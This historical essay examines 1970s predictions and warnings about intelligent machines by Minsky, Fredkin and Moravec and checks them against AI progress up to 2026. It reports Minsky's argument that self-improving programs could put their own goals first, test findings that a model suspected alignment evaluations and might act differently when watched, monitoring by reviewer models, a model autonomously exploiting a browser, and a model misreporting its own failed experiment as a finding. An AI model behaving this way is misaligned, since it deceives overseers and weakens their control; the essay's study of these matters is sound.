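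He also used a puzzle of McCarthy's, in which two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trying every arrangement is hopeless on a large board, but it isn't necessary. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

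The puzzle shows both the strength of Michie's answer and what it lacked. A person had to notice that colour mattered. Michie acknowledged that nobody had devised a program that could invent such an approach, and he called generalisation from examples the most interesting ability of all and the least understood. Knowledge had limited the combinatorial explosion where chemists or programmers had supplied it, but Dreyfus would have said that those people had done the intelligent part.

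In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory before BBC cameras at the Royal Institution in London. McCarthy's main answer, there and in print, was that Lighthill's categories left out the field's own subject, which was problem-solving as such, apart from its uses in industry and how brains do it. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy also complained that Lighthill named many researchers he had consulted but no specific papers. Michie defended the robots and could point to Edinburgh's, which had programs that could pack simple objects, recognise a few of them by sight and stack rings on pegs.

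McCarthy's reply is a good defence of AI as a science with its own subject, but it doesn't show that progress would be fast. Neither his position nor Michie's depended on early dates. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a May 1973 memorandum from McCarthy's computer files, predicts that machines will "ultimately" be able to do any intellectual task humans can, and do it faster. Michie thought that primitive working models of an integrated mind were not very far off, but treated the step from there to near-human performance as a separate question. Both views were compatible with Lighthill being right about robots for decades. British funding for AI was still cut.

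### Minsky, Fredkin and Moravec within this range

The forecasts below use different definitions. Good's is for an ultraintelligent machine, which could not come before human equivalence.

| Source | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Minsky, as printed in Life (1970) | 1973 to 1978 |
| Researchers whom Darrach consulted (1970) | About 1985 |
| Moravec (1976) | About 1986 |
| Good (1970) | 1984 to 2004 |
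| Moravec (1978) | Start of the 21st century |
| Michie's respondents (1972) | 27% by 1992, 32% from then to 2022, 42% later |
| McCarthy (1977) | 5 to 500 years |

Minsky's printed forecast is by far the earliest, and there is evidence beyond the article's errors that he never made it. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Daniel Crevier, which says Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. If so, he objected years before the deadline passed and was not merely disowning a failed prediction. A later edition of McCorduck's history also mentions a long rebuttal by Minsky. In it, Bertram Raphael says that Darrach never got a demonstration of Shakey and that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or taken out of context.

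In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the forecast "made up" and said that he had agreed with McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years. The earliest sources Muehlhauser could find for that joke are from 1977 for McCarthy and 1981 for Minsky, so Minsky may have remembered a later opinion as an earlier one. His 1967 forecast of success within a generation is a safer guide to what he thought at the time, and it puts him with the half of Michie's respondents who gave earlier dates.

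Moravec's first date matches the ten-year answer, which few of the 67 respondents seem to have chosen. His revised date was a little over 20 years away when he gave it, within the range that contained the median answer. Fredkin argued from the price of computers and the need to start worrying early, so his view cannot be compared with the respondents' answers by date.

All three were closer to their colleagues in their views on displacement. Minsky had warned only of a risk, and about half of those who answered Michie's question agreed that the risk was more than negligible. Fredkin was more pessimistic but conceded that there might be a way to avoid displacement, so his view falls somewhere between the answers "substantial" and "overwhelming".

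Moravec treated the outcome as close to certain, so he belongs with the few who voted for "overwhelming". His readiness to accept it is harder to compare, because Michie did not ask whether a takeover would be bad. The group at Villa Serbelloni came closest to that question when they imagined people merging with intelligent machines in "mixed societies". According to Powell's account of Green's outline, they put this under a heading for what was "controversial as to whether good or bad", separate from the risks and the benefits.

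## Whether the statements were warnings, provocations or publicity

Michie's respondents had little to gain from the answers they ticked on a questionnaire. But Minsky, Fredkin and Moravec made their claims in public, in a field that depended largely on ARPA funding. They may have believed what they said, but they may also have enjoyed shocking people or hoped to make their work look important.

### What each reading predicts

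Someone who sincerely warns of a danger can be expected to do something about it, and to repeat the warning even where it brings no benefit, such as in a technical journal or among colleagues tired of hearing it. A provocateur wants a reaction, so he will suit the claim to the audience, choose the most startling wording and drop the subject when nobody reacts. A publicist says whatever brings in money or fame, so his claim should appear in grant proposals, become more emphatic when budgets are at risk and disappear if it starts to put sponsors off.

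Motives are often mixed. A researcher may believe that machines will escape human control, provoke a reporter by joking that they might keep people as pets, and be pleased when the magazine prints it. It therefore makes sense to judge the date, the warning and the wording separately. Whether he acted on the prediction or kept repeating it can also be a misleading test of sincerity. A sincere person may do nothing because he thinks the danger is a century away, and a publicist may repeat a claim for decades if it keeps selling books.

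A claim made for effect can still be true, but the speaker's motive matters most when the audience has to take his word for it. Life printed Minsky's forecast of three to eight years without any reasoning, so a reader in 1970 could only rely on his standing. The argument about the off switch came with reasons, which anyone can check without knowing why he offered them.

### How MIT won ARPA's money

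In the 1960s Minsky's laboratory got its money through people who knew him. Minsky recalled in his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos* (AI Magazine, 1983) that Licklider was a friend who had once taught him psychology, and that Licklider's successors at ARPA, including Ivan Sutherland and Larry Roberts, were "recent former students of ours". He called the period a golden age. These officials could judge the research for themselves, so they would have learned nothing new from an alarming interview in a picture magazine.

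Funding terms became stricter from 1969. According to the National Research Council, Roberts took charge of ARPA's computing office that year and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. He then had to defend that line to the Defense Department and Congress, and he asked the laboratories for interim reports and more tangible results. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment that year, amid public anger over the Vietnam War and the military's hold on American science. The amendment limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Some military sponsors quickly cut their basic research. ARPA's funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, but researchers there felt constrained.

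Minsky told the story differently. He counted Roberts among the brilliant people who had protected the laboratory. He dated the change to the early 1970s and said this was "perhaps because we hadn't found another brilliant youngster" to send to Washington. ARPA then "even tried to influence the content of our proposals". Neither he nor Papert could deal with this, so they made Patrick Winston director. Most scientists would expect a sponsor to have views on the proposals it funds, so Minsky's indignation suggests that he had previously had to do little to sell his work to sponsors.

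ARPA's work on speech shows that funders, as well as laboratories, exaggerated. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that would understand continuous speech. He wanted it to handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Newell and Licklider recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Carnegie Mellon's program, HARPY, came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand, and some ARPA managers thought the programme had failed. The agency ended it and did not fund the five further years that Roberts had planned, according to the National Research Council.

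Moravec put more of the blame on researchers. In a recollection quoted in Technology's Stories, he said that many of them "were caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration" because their first promises to ARPA had been far too optimistic. He was a graduate student for much of the 1970s and did not negotiate the grants, so he may have been repeating what older researchers told him. The damage was also limited, since the Communications of the ACM article denies that there was a "first AI winter" and finds that the AI community grew steadily through the decade.

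### Whether talk of a takeover paid

Promises of capable machines probably helped the field attract money at first and lose some of it later. There is less reason to think that predictions of machines taking over affected funding. After the Mansfield Amendment, an ARPA official had to show that research would serve a military function, and a warning that the resulting machine might disobey its commanders would hardly have helped him do so. In Britain, where the government did cut AI funding, Lighthill complained that robots could do too little.

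The closest thing to a direct test of the publicity explanation is a funding proposal. In December 1970, within weeks of the Life article, Minsky and Papert (1970) set out their laboratory's plans in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. They listed three areas for practical applications: machines that handle objects by sight, programs that understand stories, and advanced applied mathematics. They did not mention a takeover or give a date for human equivalence. Almost the only deadline in the proposal is for better mechanical hands, which they expected ARPA's projects to need "within two or three years".

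They were also frank about how weak the programs were. Once a task required any understanding of space, time or people's desires, they wrote, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Their showpiece was Terry Winograd's program, which discussed and moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. They warned twice that the demonstration made the program look better than it was, because the demonstration used most of the program's vocabulary and would go badly if the operator changed the subject.

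One of their examples was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that the crow drops its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice, but a program could not. Rewriting the story in the simplest grammar would not have helped, because the hard part was "to understand at all", and nobody had given the program any knowledge of flattery or of why people say things other than to inform.

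Two passages come closer to the views Life attributed to Minsky. He and Papert were convinced that a powerful intelligence could operate in the real world with the equivalent of fewer than a million statements. At fifty usable statements a working day, one person would need about 80 years to write a million, and a team of twenty would need four. An optimist could use that calculation to predict such a machine in the 1970s, but Minsky and Papert thought it unreasonable to start the project before they had convincing prototypes. They described their work at the time as scouting out the problems in making those prototypes.

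They also described a "bootstrapping" threshold, beyond which a program would know enough to propose and correct its own models and to learn by reading and arguing. The 1966 article had described the same self-improvement, but here they presented it as a research goal, with no hint of danger.

The proposal is strong evidence against the idea that Minsky used takeover talk to win grants. It is weaker evidence against the idea that he wanted wider fame, because Life's readers included voters and members of Congress who would not see a technical memo. Yet if Darrach quoted him correctly, Minsky complained in the magazine that the Pentagon did not understand what it was paying for, which was unlikely to please a sponsor. The proposal contains no such complaint, but he could have warned his former students in person, and few applicants would tell a sponsor in writing that their work might be dangerous.

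### Doubts about hardware

Concern about funding may have affected what researchers left out. Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers* that many people in the early days of AI had suspected that existing machines were much too small. He said the field had since "swept under the rug" the idea that they might still be vastly inadequate. He attributed this to wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done about the problem, and a fear that admitting it would make AI look impractical, "resulting in reduced funding".

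If he was right, the public heard a one-sided account. A reader who knew that a leading laboratory's computer might be a million times too slow would have dismissed a forecast of three to eight years. Leaving this out would have made such forecasts more believable, even if the people who made them were sincere.

But Moravec named nobody, and he was arguing for bigger computers at the time. Some of his colleagues had said openly why they disagreed with him, McCarthy within weeks of receiving his essay. Minsky and Papert had contrasted a "power theory", in which progress comes from faster machines or better methods of search, with a "knowledge theory", in which it comes from better ways to express and use what people know. They thought some combination of the two was right but put their effort into knowledge. Researchers who believed that hardware was not the main obstacle had no doubts to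 hide. Fear for funding may well have kept others quiet, but Moravec's remark is an insider's impression and does not show how many.

### What Minsky wrote later

Minsky returned to the subject in print at least three times after 1980, and these texts avoid the uncertainty about Darrach's quotations. The earliest, *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982), appeared in AI Magazine, where most readers were colleagues who would not have been impressed by a lurid prediction. Minsky wrote that it would be "a long time" before anyone knew enough about common sense to make machines as smart as people. However, he saw no special difficulty in giving programs the insight to change and improve themselves once they could understand how simpler programs work, though he added that this "might not be so wise to do."

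He then explained why people might do it anyway. It could be too risky to give a robot an important long-term task if it had no idea of its own abilities, since it might start projects it could not finish. A machine that has to solve new kinds of problems may also need to understand how it solves easier ones. Any really robust problem solver might therefore have to know itself well enough to alter itself, which would also let it depart from its original design. Minsky proposed no safeguard. He thought his generation was lucky that it could leave the choice to later ones, and he trusted them not to build such machines without good reasons.

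Minsky's fullest warning came two years later in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), an afterword to the science fiction story. He expected that people would one day stop writing programs step by step and instead say what they wanted, leaving an intelligent program to work out how to do it. That would expose them to accidents, because the more methods they left open to the machine, the more ways it could misread their goals. They might not notice until it was "too late to turn back".

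Minsky thought people would also deceive themselves about what they were asking for. In his view, people have no single inner self that has clear wishes and merely struggles to express them, though they like to imagine one. He suggested that a sensible person offered three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what they wanted most.

Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" would come when people built goal-seeking programs that made themselves more and more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the programs to put their own goals ahead of human ones. Those goals might even look kind, like those of the robots in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from themselves. This argument is better than the one in *Life*, where Darrach barely explained why a machine would override an instruction to serve human interests. It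 does not require the machine to be malicious or to want to rule. But Minsky's illustrations all came from fiction, and he did not estimate how likely such an accident was.

Minsky's afterword reached readers who had bought a story about dangerous programs, so it could have been a provocation as well as a warning. What he told people in business is better evidence of his intent. According to Zhurnaly, a website whose author kept a transcript, he used much of the same material in an after-dinner speech at the Personal Computer Forum in 1985. If the transcript includes the passage on the ultimate risk, he repeated the warning to an audience that had come to hear about products. Wikipedia's *AI winter* reports that in 1984 he and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, had already warned businesses that enthusiasm for AI had got out of control and that disappointment would follow. Someone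 seeking publicity would have had little reason to discourage that enthusiasm.

### From alarm to welcome

Minsky's tone was very different a decade later. In his Scientific American article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered the title question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace their worn-out bodies and eventually their brains with manufactured parts, thereby turning themselves into machines. He saw little sense in thinking of "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's name for the future machines, "mind-children". They might think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year.

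In this article, Minsky advised care with anything that can reproduce itself, and he asked what the mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes. He did not discuss a machine that puts its own goals first. Comparing the control of machines to raising children makes the problem look easier than his own afterword had suggested. Human children inherit most of their parents' nature before anyone teaches them anything, whereas a machine has only what it gets from its designers or its own learning.

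Marvin Minsky's alarm about intelligent machines overlapped with his welcome of them. He had hinted at welcome as early as 1966, when he added "assuming that we would want to" to his remark about controlling the machines, and he returned to the danger in a 1998 interview with The New York Times, which the blog Afflictor reproduces. John McCarthy believed that people could build smart machines without humanlike emotions. Minsky replied that they would have to go "to great lengths" to stop machines from becoming acquisitive and wanting to control things. Solving a problem takes resources, he argued, and these may be limited, so a machine could start to compete with people just by trying to do its job.

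He emphasised danger when he wrote about how programs pursue goals, and rescue when he wrote about ageing and death. The two attitudes are compatible, since a person can look forward to having clever descendants and still fear a badly designed machine. But someone who read only one of these texts would have got a very one-sided idea of his views.

### Minsky's manner

People who met Minsky described him as a tease. The technology writer Steven Levy, who first met him in 1982, remembered him in a tribute as "impish" and said that every other remark he made invited puzzlement. In an early 1990s interview about his novel *The Turing Option*, Minsky said that people who lived until 2023 might be able to live forever if they had enough money. Asked who would choose the survivors, he replied that people normally select by fighting and that the alternative was a committee.

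Minsky could be just as teasing in his technical work. "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", a survey of the field that he wrote in 1960, opens with a visitor from another planet who hears that mechanical brains may overwhelm humanity. The visitor looks for them and finds a few machines proving "mathematical theorems of rather undistinguished character". Yet in the same paragraph Minsky stated the main premise of the alarm he was mocking, writing, apparently in earnest, that an era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines was about to begin.

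The former associate who warned Horgan about Minsky's outrageous remarks also told him that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it", Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*. When Horgan later objected that science done by machines would not be human science, Minsky called him a racist. Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. Minsky went on to call people "dressed up chimpanzees" who ought to devote themselves to creating beings smarter than themselves.

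The associate meant the rule for a single conversation, but it also works across a career. Minsky wrote about the prospect of machines improving themselves beyond human control in 1966, 1982 and 1984, so that idea passes. The forecast of three to eight years fails, because Life is the only source for it and Minsky told his colleagues something very different in 1982. The line about pets also fails. It appears in a passage from a book by the journalist John Markoff, reproduced by Afflictor, but the passage introduces it with "Minsky is said to have responded" and may only be repeating Life.

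Levy and Horgan met him 12 and 23 years after the Life interview, so their accounts of his manner may not show how he behaved at the time. They are also weak evidence of what he believed, because a man who enjoys shocking people can do it with things he thinks are true, and may prefer to.

### Verdicts on the three men

Minsky was probably sincere about the danger and provocative in how he described it. He stated the main idea under his own name over many years, to both technical and general readers, and left it out of the one document where it could have won him a grant. The strongest evidence against his sincerity is that he did so little about the danger. He kept working on the technology and left the decision about self-improving machines to people not yet born. He could hardly have been so relaxed if he had expected such a machine by 1978. His inaction makes more sense if he thought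 the danger was real but distant, as he wrote in 1982, and it is another reason to doubt the dates in *Life*.

Fredkin too was probably sincere. He had less need of money than the other two, since his company's shares had made him rich on paper before he became a professor. His warnings annoyed colleagues, and he voiced some version of his views in 1963, in the late 1970s and in 1982. However, he bought an island because he expected a world war, and he is not known to have spent anything comparable on protecting people from intelligent machines. This is partly because an island would not have protected him from a machine a million times smarter than he was, but he could still have paid a few researchers to study the protective measures he said society needed.

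His tone also changed with the audience. He gave McCorduck a list of dangers, but told the BBC that AI was one of the three great events in the history of the universe. Both fit his belief that AI would be enormously important, so the difference is weak evidence of insincerity. It does suggest that he liked grand statements, and because much of the record is his own talk, the verdict on him is less certain than the one on Minsky.

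Moravec was sincere but was not warning anyone. He thought machines would displace people and told readers to be glad of it. He showed his sincerity by working to bring this about, building robots and designing a computer with a million processors. He also held to the claim. In a May 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted that within half a century robots would learn like mammals. In the Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His persistence is weaker evidence of sincerity than Minsky's, because by then such predictions were bringing him a wide readership.

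Hans Moravec's early essays show signs of showmanship. He headed one part of *Today's Computers* "Harangue", and after remarking that it was presumptuous of him to say, he finished with the possibility that merging minds might turn the entire universe into "an extended thinking entity". Self-interest may also have shortened his timetable. He gave the ten-year date in a plea to colleagues for bigger computers, where a near date made the purchase look worthwhile. But self-interest does not explain why he argued that robots would succeed humanity, because he published that argument in a science fiction magazine, whose readers could not get him computers.

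## How the predicted dates and mechanisms have held up

Enough time has passed to check the near date that Moravec chose. The forecasters of the 1970s also expected that more computing power would produce general intelligence, that intelligent machines would improve themselves, and that people would lose control of the result. These mechanisms should be judged separately from the dates, because a mechanism can start working decades after the predicted date, and a forecaster can be right about an outcome for bad reasons.

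### The dates

| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as printed in Life: a machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed |
| Researchers whom Darrach consulted: the same | About 1985 | Failed |
| Moravec: human equivalence | 1986 to 1988 | Failed |
| Moravec: the same for the price of a pocket calculator | 2001 to 2003 | Failed |
| Moravec (1978): a human-equivalent machine for ten million dollars | Start of the 21st century | Enough hardware by his own measure, but no such machine |
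| Moravec (1998): cheap hardware as powerful as a brain | 2020s | Roughly met |
| Moravec (1999): a robot with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open |

Moravec's first two forecasts each give a range of dates because he counted ten years from the time of writing and dated the paper both 1976 and 1978. None of the early dates was close to correct. Moravec (1998) later estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs in 1990 were still running on computers with barely the power of an insect. Of the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972, all but the 42 per cent who expected to wait more than 50 years chose dates that have since proved wrong.

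### How Moravec moved his date

Moravec's 1998 estimate again starts from the retina, which detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

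His earlier forecast about pocket calculators was for a machine at roughly the same price, since a million-dollar machine that gets ten times cheaper every five years costs $1,000 after 15 years. He had therefore moved his predicted date for a machine at that price back by about two decades.

In 1976 Moravec put the brain at about a million PDP-10s, or just under a million MIPS. His 1998 figure was about a hundred times higher, mainly because he changed how he scaled up from the eye to the brain. His estimate of the computation needed to process one point of a picture had hardly changed. The 1976 figure of 160 seconds for a million points is about 160 instructions a point, against 100 in 1998. His original method made the whole brain equal to only about 600 layers of neurons working at the speed of the eye. In 1998 he instead compared volumes and took the brain to be equal to 100,000 retinas.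 That assumes the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina, which nobody had shown.

He had assumed that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every five years. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the power required delays his predicted date by ten years. Leaving out the extra fall in price that he had expected from computers in stoves and cars adds another five. The assumed rate was also too optimistic. His own chart of 150 machines shows computing power per dollar growing a thousandfold every 20 years for much of the century, or tenfold in nearly seven years, although growth later sped up.

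By 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and performed a few million MIPS, more than Moravec had once thought a mind required. His 1978 forecast was therefore about right for hardware, but no machine was close to human equivalence. Moravec argued that nobody would use such an expensive computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He also pointed out that computers had become a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI laboratories had bought ever cheaper machines that still ran at about 1 MIPS.

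This is a fair explanation of why nobody had tested his theory, but it does not show that the programs would have worked on faster machines. It also shows that his 1970s predictions covered what computers would cost but overlooked who would pay to run AI programs on them.

Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the power of a 3-million-MIPS machine when it played chess, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so if Deep Blue had needed three times the power, he could have called one tenth plausible instead.

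The revised hardware forecast has roughly come true. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can perform about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions in Moravec's estimate. The comparison is loose, because the card reaches that speed only when it performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once.

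In 1999 Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had become powerful enough to match the whole brain. He gave no deadline for programmers to catch up with the hardware, so his prediction is hard to disprove. His interim forecast for 2010 was easier to test. He expected that by then robots as big as people, with 5,000-MIPS minds like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but nobody could buy such a robot that year.

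### Whether such misses were typical

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The experts' predictions contradicted one another widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

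By that standard, Minsky's printed forecast was unusually short, and so was Moravec's first, which was ten years. The other researchers who told Darrach "Give us 15 years" were giving an ordinary answer. Moravec's 1978 forecast of about 22 years was also ordinary. In 1999 he predicted a human-level robot in 41 years, so he did not keep AI a constant number of years away, which forecasters are often accused of doing.

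Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people should expect such predictions to be poor, because experts develop good judgement where they learn quickly whether they were right. The forecast in Life failed quickly, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out.

Their database consists of public predictions, which biases it toward bold people, who are more likely than doubtful ones to announce a date. Michie's respondents, who only had to tick an answer, mostly chose later dates. The failed predictions of the 1970s were therefore more typical of people who published dates than of the field as a whole.

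A long run of forecasts gave dates that were too early, but the next error could be in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, were furthest off. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. But these forecasters were extending measured trends by a year or two, and Minsky had no such trend to extend. Success in short-range forecasting is weak evidence that anyone can predict when machines will match humans.

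### General ability

Machines have matched human abilities later than predicted, and only in part. Current AI models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, two items on the list in Life, but greasing a car, another item, also requires a body. The models are better than most people at some difficult tasks but unreliable at others that a competent employee does every week.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, gave models some of its regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to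 work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, a gap that a forecaster could not have predicted from Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two were about equal.

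Minsky's printed forecast concerned an average person, who could not do a researcher's job at Epoch either, so the results don't prove that the models fall short of his standard. But they do show a weakness in the idea that machines would match people at a single moment. GPT-6 Astra could run an experiment that most people could not, but it failed to notice a mistake that many people would have spotted.

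Leading researchers still put the event in the future. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of a machine that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can before 2028. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Legg's colleague Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two or three years. Hassabis sets a more demanding standard, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Both men help to run Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. If Legg's machine arrives in 2027, it will come 49 years after 1978, the latest date in Minsky's printed forecast.

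Even then, Minsky would deserve little credit for predicting how it came about. He and Papert expected to supply a machine with knowledge, perhaps fewer than a million statements, whereas today's models learn mostly from enormous quantities of text. Moravec's insistence on the importance of computing power looks better. In 1998 he also expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers became more powerful, and he cited a speech recogniser that had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. But McCarthy also had a point when he denied that researchers in 1976 already knew the necessary methods, since current models use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

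### Machines that improve machines

AI is already speeding up AI research, although it has not matched people in every area. This fits Minsky's 1966 article better than the forecast in *Life*, in which machines begin to improve themselves only after they match humans.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

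OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents (models that work through a task on their own) completed an estimated 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

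Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can devise new methods as well as carry out tasks, and devising methods is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results for a single technique, and a model might do better on another.

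The prediction that machines would help to improve machines has therefore come true in part, decades late, but the prediction that this would lead to runaway improvement remains untested. Progress has been slower than Minsky was reported to expect, and far slower than Fredkin's "matter of hours". There are signs that it is speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2's record score on Epoch's index was above the earlier trend. But they also found that the computing capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5 times a year, so better models are not necessarily evidence of runaway improvement. OpenAI expects bottlenecks elsewhere in research to hold back the overall pace.

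### Cheap computers and lone inventors

Fredkin was right that computers would become extraordinarily cheap, but so far he has been wrong about what would follow. The most capable models come from large companies with vast data centres full of specialised chips, rather than from a newspaper boy or a mad genius in the mountains. These data centres are also much easier to find than a home computer, and Bogaart and colleagues could estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power had ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent in China.

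His fear is better supported if it concerns using AI rather than inventing it. In Epoch's controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser without human help for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. Training the model was expensive, but once it was public, a person with modest means could run it. That bears out part of his argument about licensing, since a government could watch the few companies able to train such a model and still have trouble recalling a copy.

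### Oversight and control

The warning that people would find the machines hard to monitor has held up best. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and some recently did not, including one during the institute's own testing. In one of the institute's tests, a model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which would make good results less reassuring.

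Complexity is part of the difficulty, as Darrach expected, but developers can also read the text in which a model plans its actions, which his sources did not foresee. They commonly have another advanced model review both that text and the actions. This resembles Fredkin's idea that society would need artificial intelligence to protect itself from artificial intelligence, and it has the weakness he recognised, because the reviewing model may have the same faults as the one it reviews.

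The difficulty of monitoring machines is only one premise of Minsky's argument. His conclusion, that people might lose control and never regain it, remains untested. People at OpenAI still decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system, but this is only mildly reassuring because Minsky's argument was about machines far more capable than their owners and already in charge of things their owners could not do without.

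Moravec's prediction that machines would displace people through economic competition is also untested, though the first step has begun on a small scale. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their study because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. They expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard. For Moravec's prediction to come true, people would have to hand over whole jobs, then the authority to run a company or a country, and rivals that kept people in charge would have to fall behind. Moravec also proposed mind transfer as a way for individuals to avoid being displaced, but nobody has yet tried it on a human being.

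## How singularity writers and sceptics reused the statements

Moravec kept his 1970s ideas in circulation by reworking his Stanford essays in *Mind Children* (1988), the book that Vernor Vinge and others cited. Minsky's and Fredkin's remarks took longer to resurface. Minsky had disowned the *Life* interview, and Fredkin's answers stayed in McCorduck's history until people looking for early forecasts or warnings found them.

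### Moravec's reworking of his own essays

An early correspondent of Moravec's recalled on Zhurnaly that some of the essays behind *Mind Children* were taking shape in about 1976. The wording supports this. The 1978 version of *Today's Computers* by Moravec and the book, as lukeprog quotes it, both contain the sentence "The universe is one random event after another." Both then list a deadly virus and an asteroid, in the same words and the same order. Elsewhere the two texts differ slightly:

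| Subject | *Today's Computers* (1978 version) | *Mind Children* (1988) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only as clever as people | "enormous advantages over humans in competitive situations" | "enormous advantages in competitive situations" |
| The Sun | "the sun will go nova" | "the sun will expand" |
| Invaders from the stars | "a culture that didn't try to slow down its own evolution" | No description |
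| Last disaster on the list | "any number of other things" | "a black hole will swallow the galaxy" |
| What has to grow | "The bigger, more diverse and competent our offspring are" | "The bigger, more diverse, and competent a culture is" |

The change to the Sun corrects a mistake, but the change in the last row affects the argument. The "offspring" of 1978 are machines, which Moravec had just described as descendants of human culture but not of human genes, so he was openly asking readers to accept successors. A "culture" might still include people, so the same sentence in the book sounds more like advice on how humanity can survive.

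The rest of this paragraph of *Mind Children*, including the "finite chance of surviving forever", comes from the companion essay of 1978. That essay's question, why any sane human would not try to delay intelligent machines, became in the book why people should "rush headlong" towards them. Both essays were ten years old when the book appeared.

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) described learning as a faster kind of evolution than the one that works through DNA. He had made the same comparison in the 1978 essay to explain why people could not keep up with machines.

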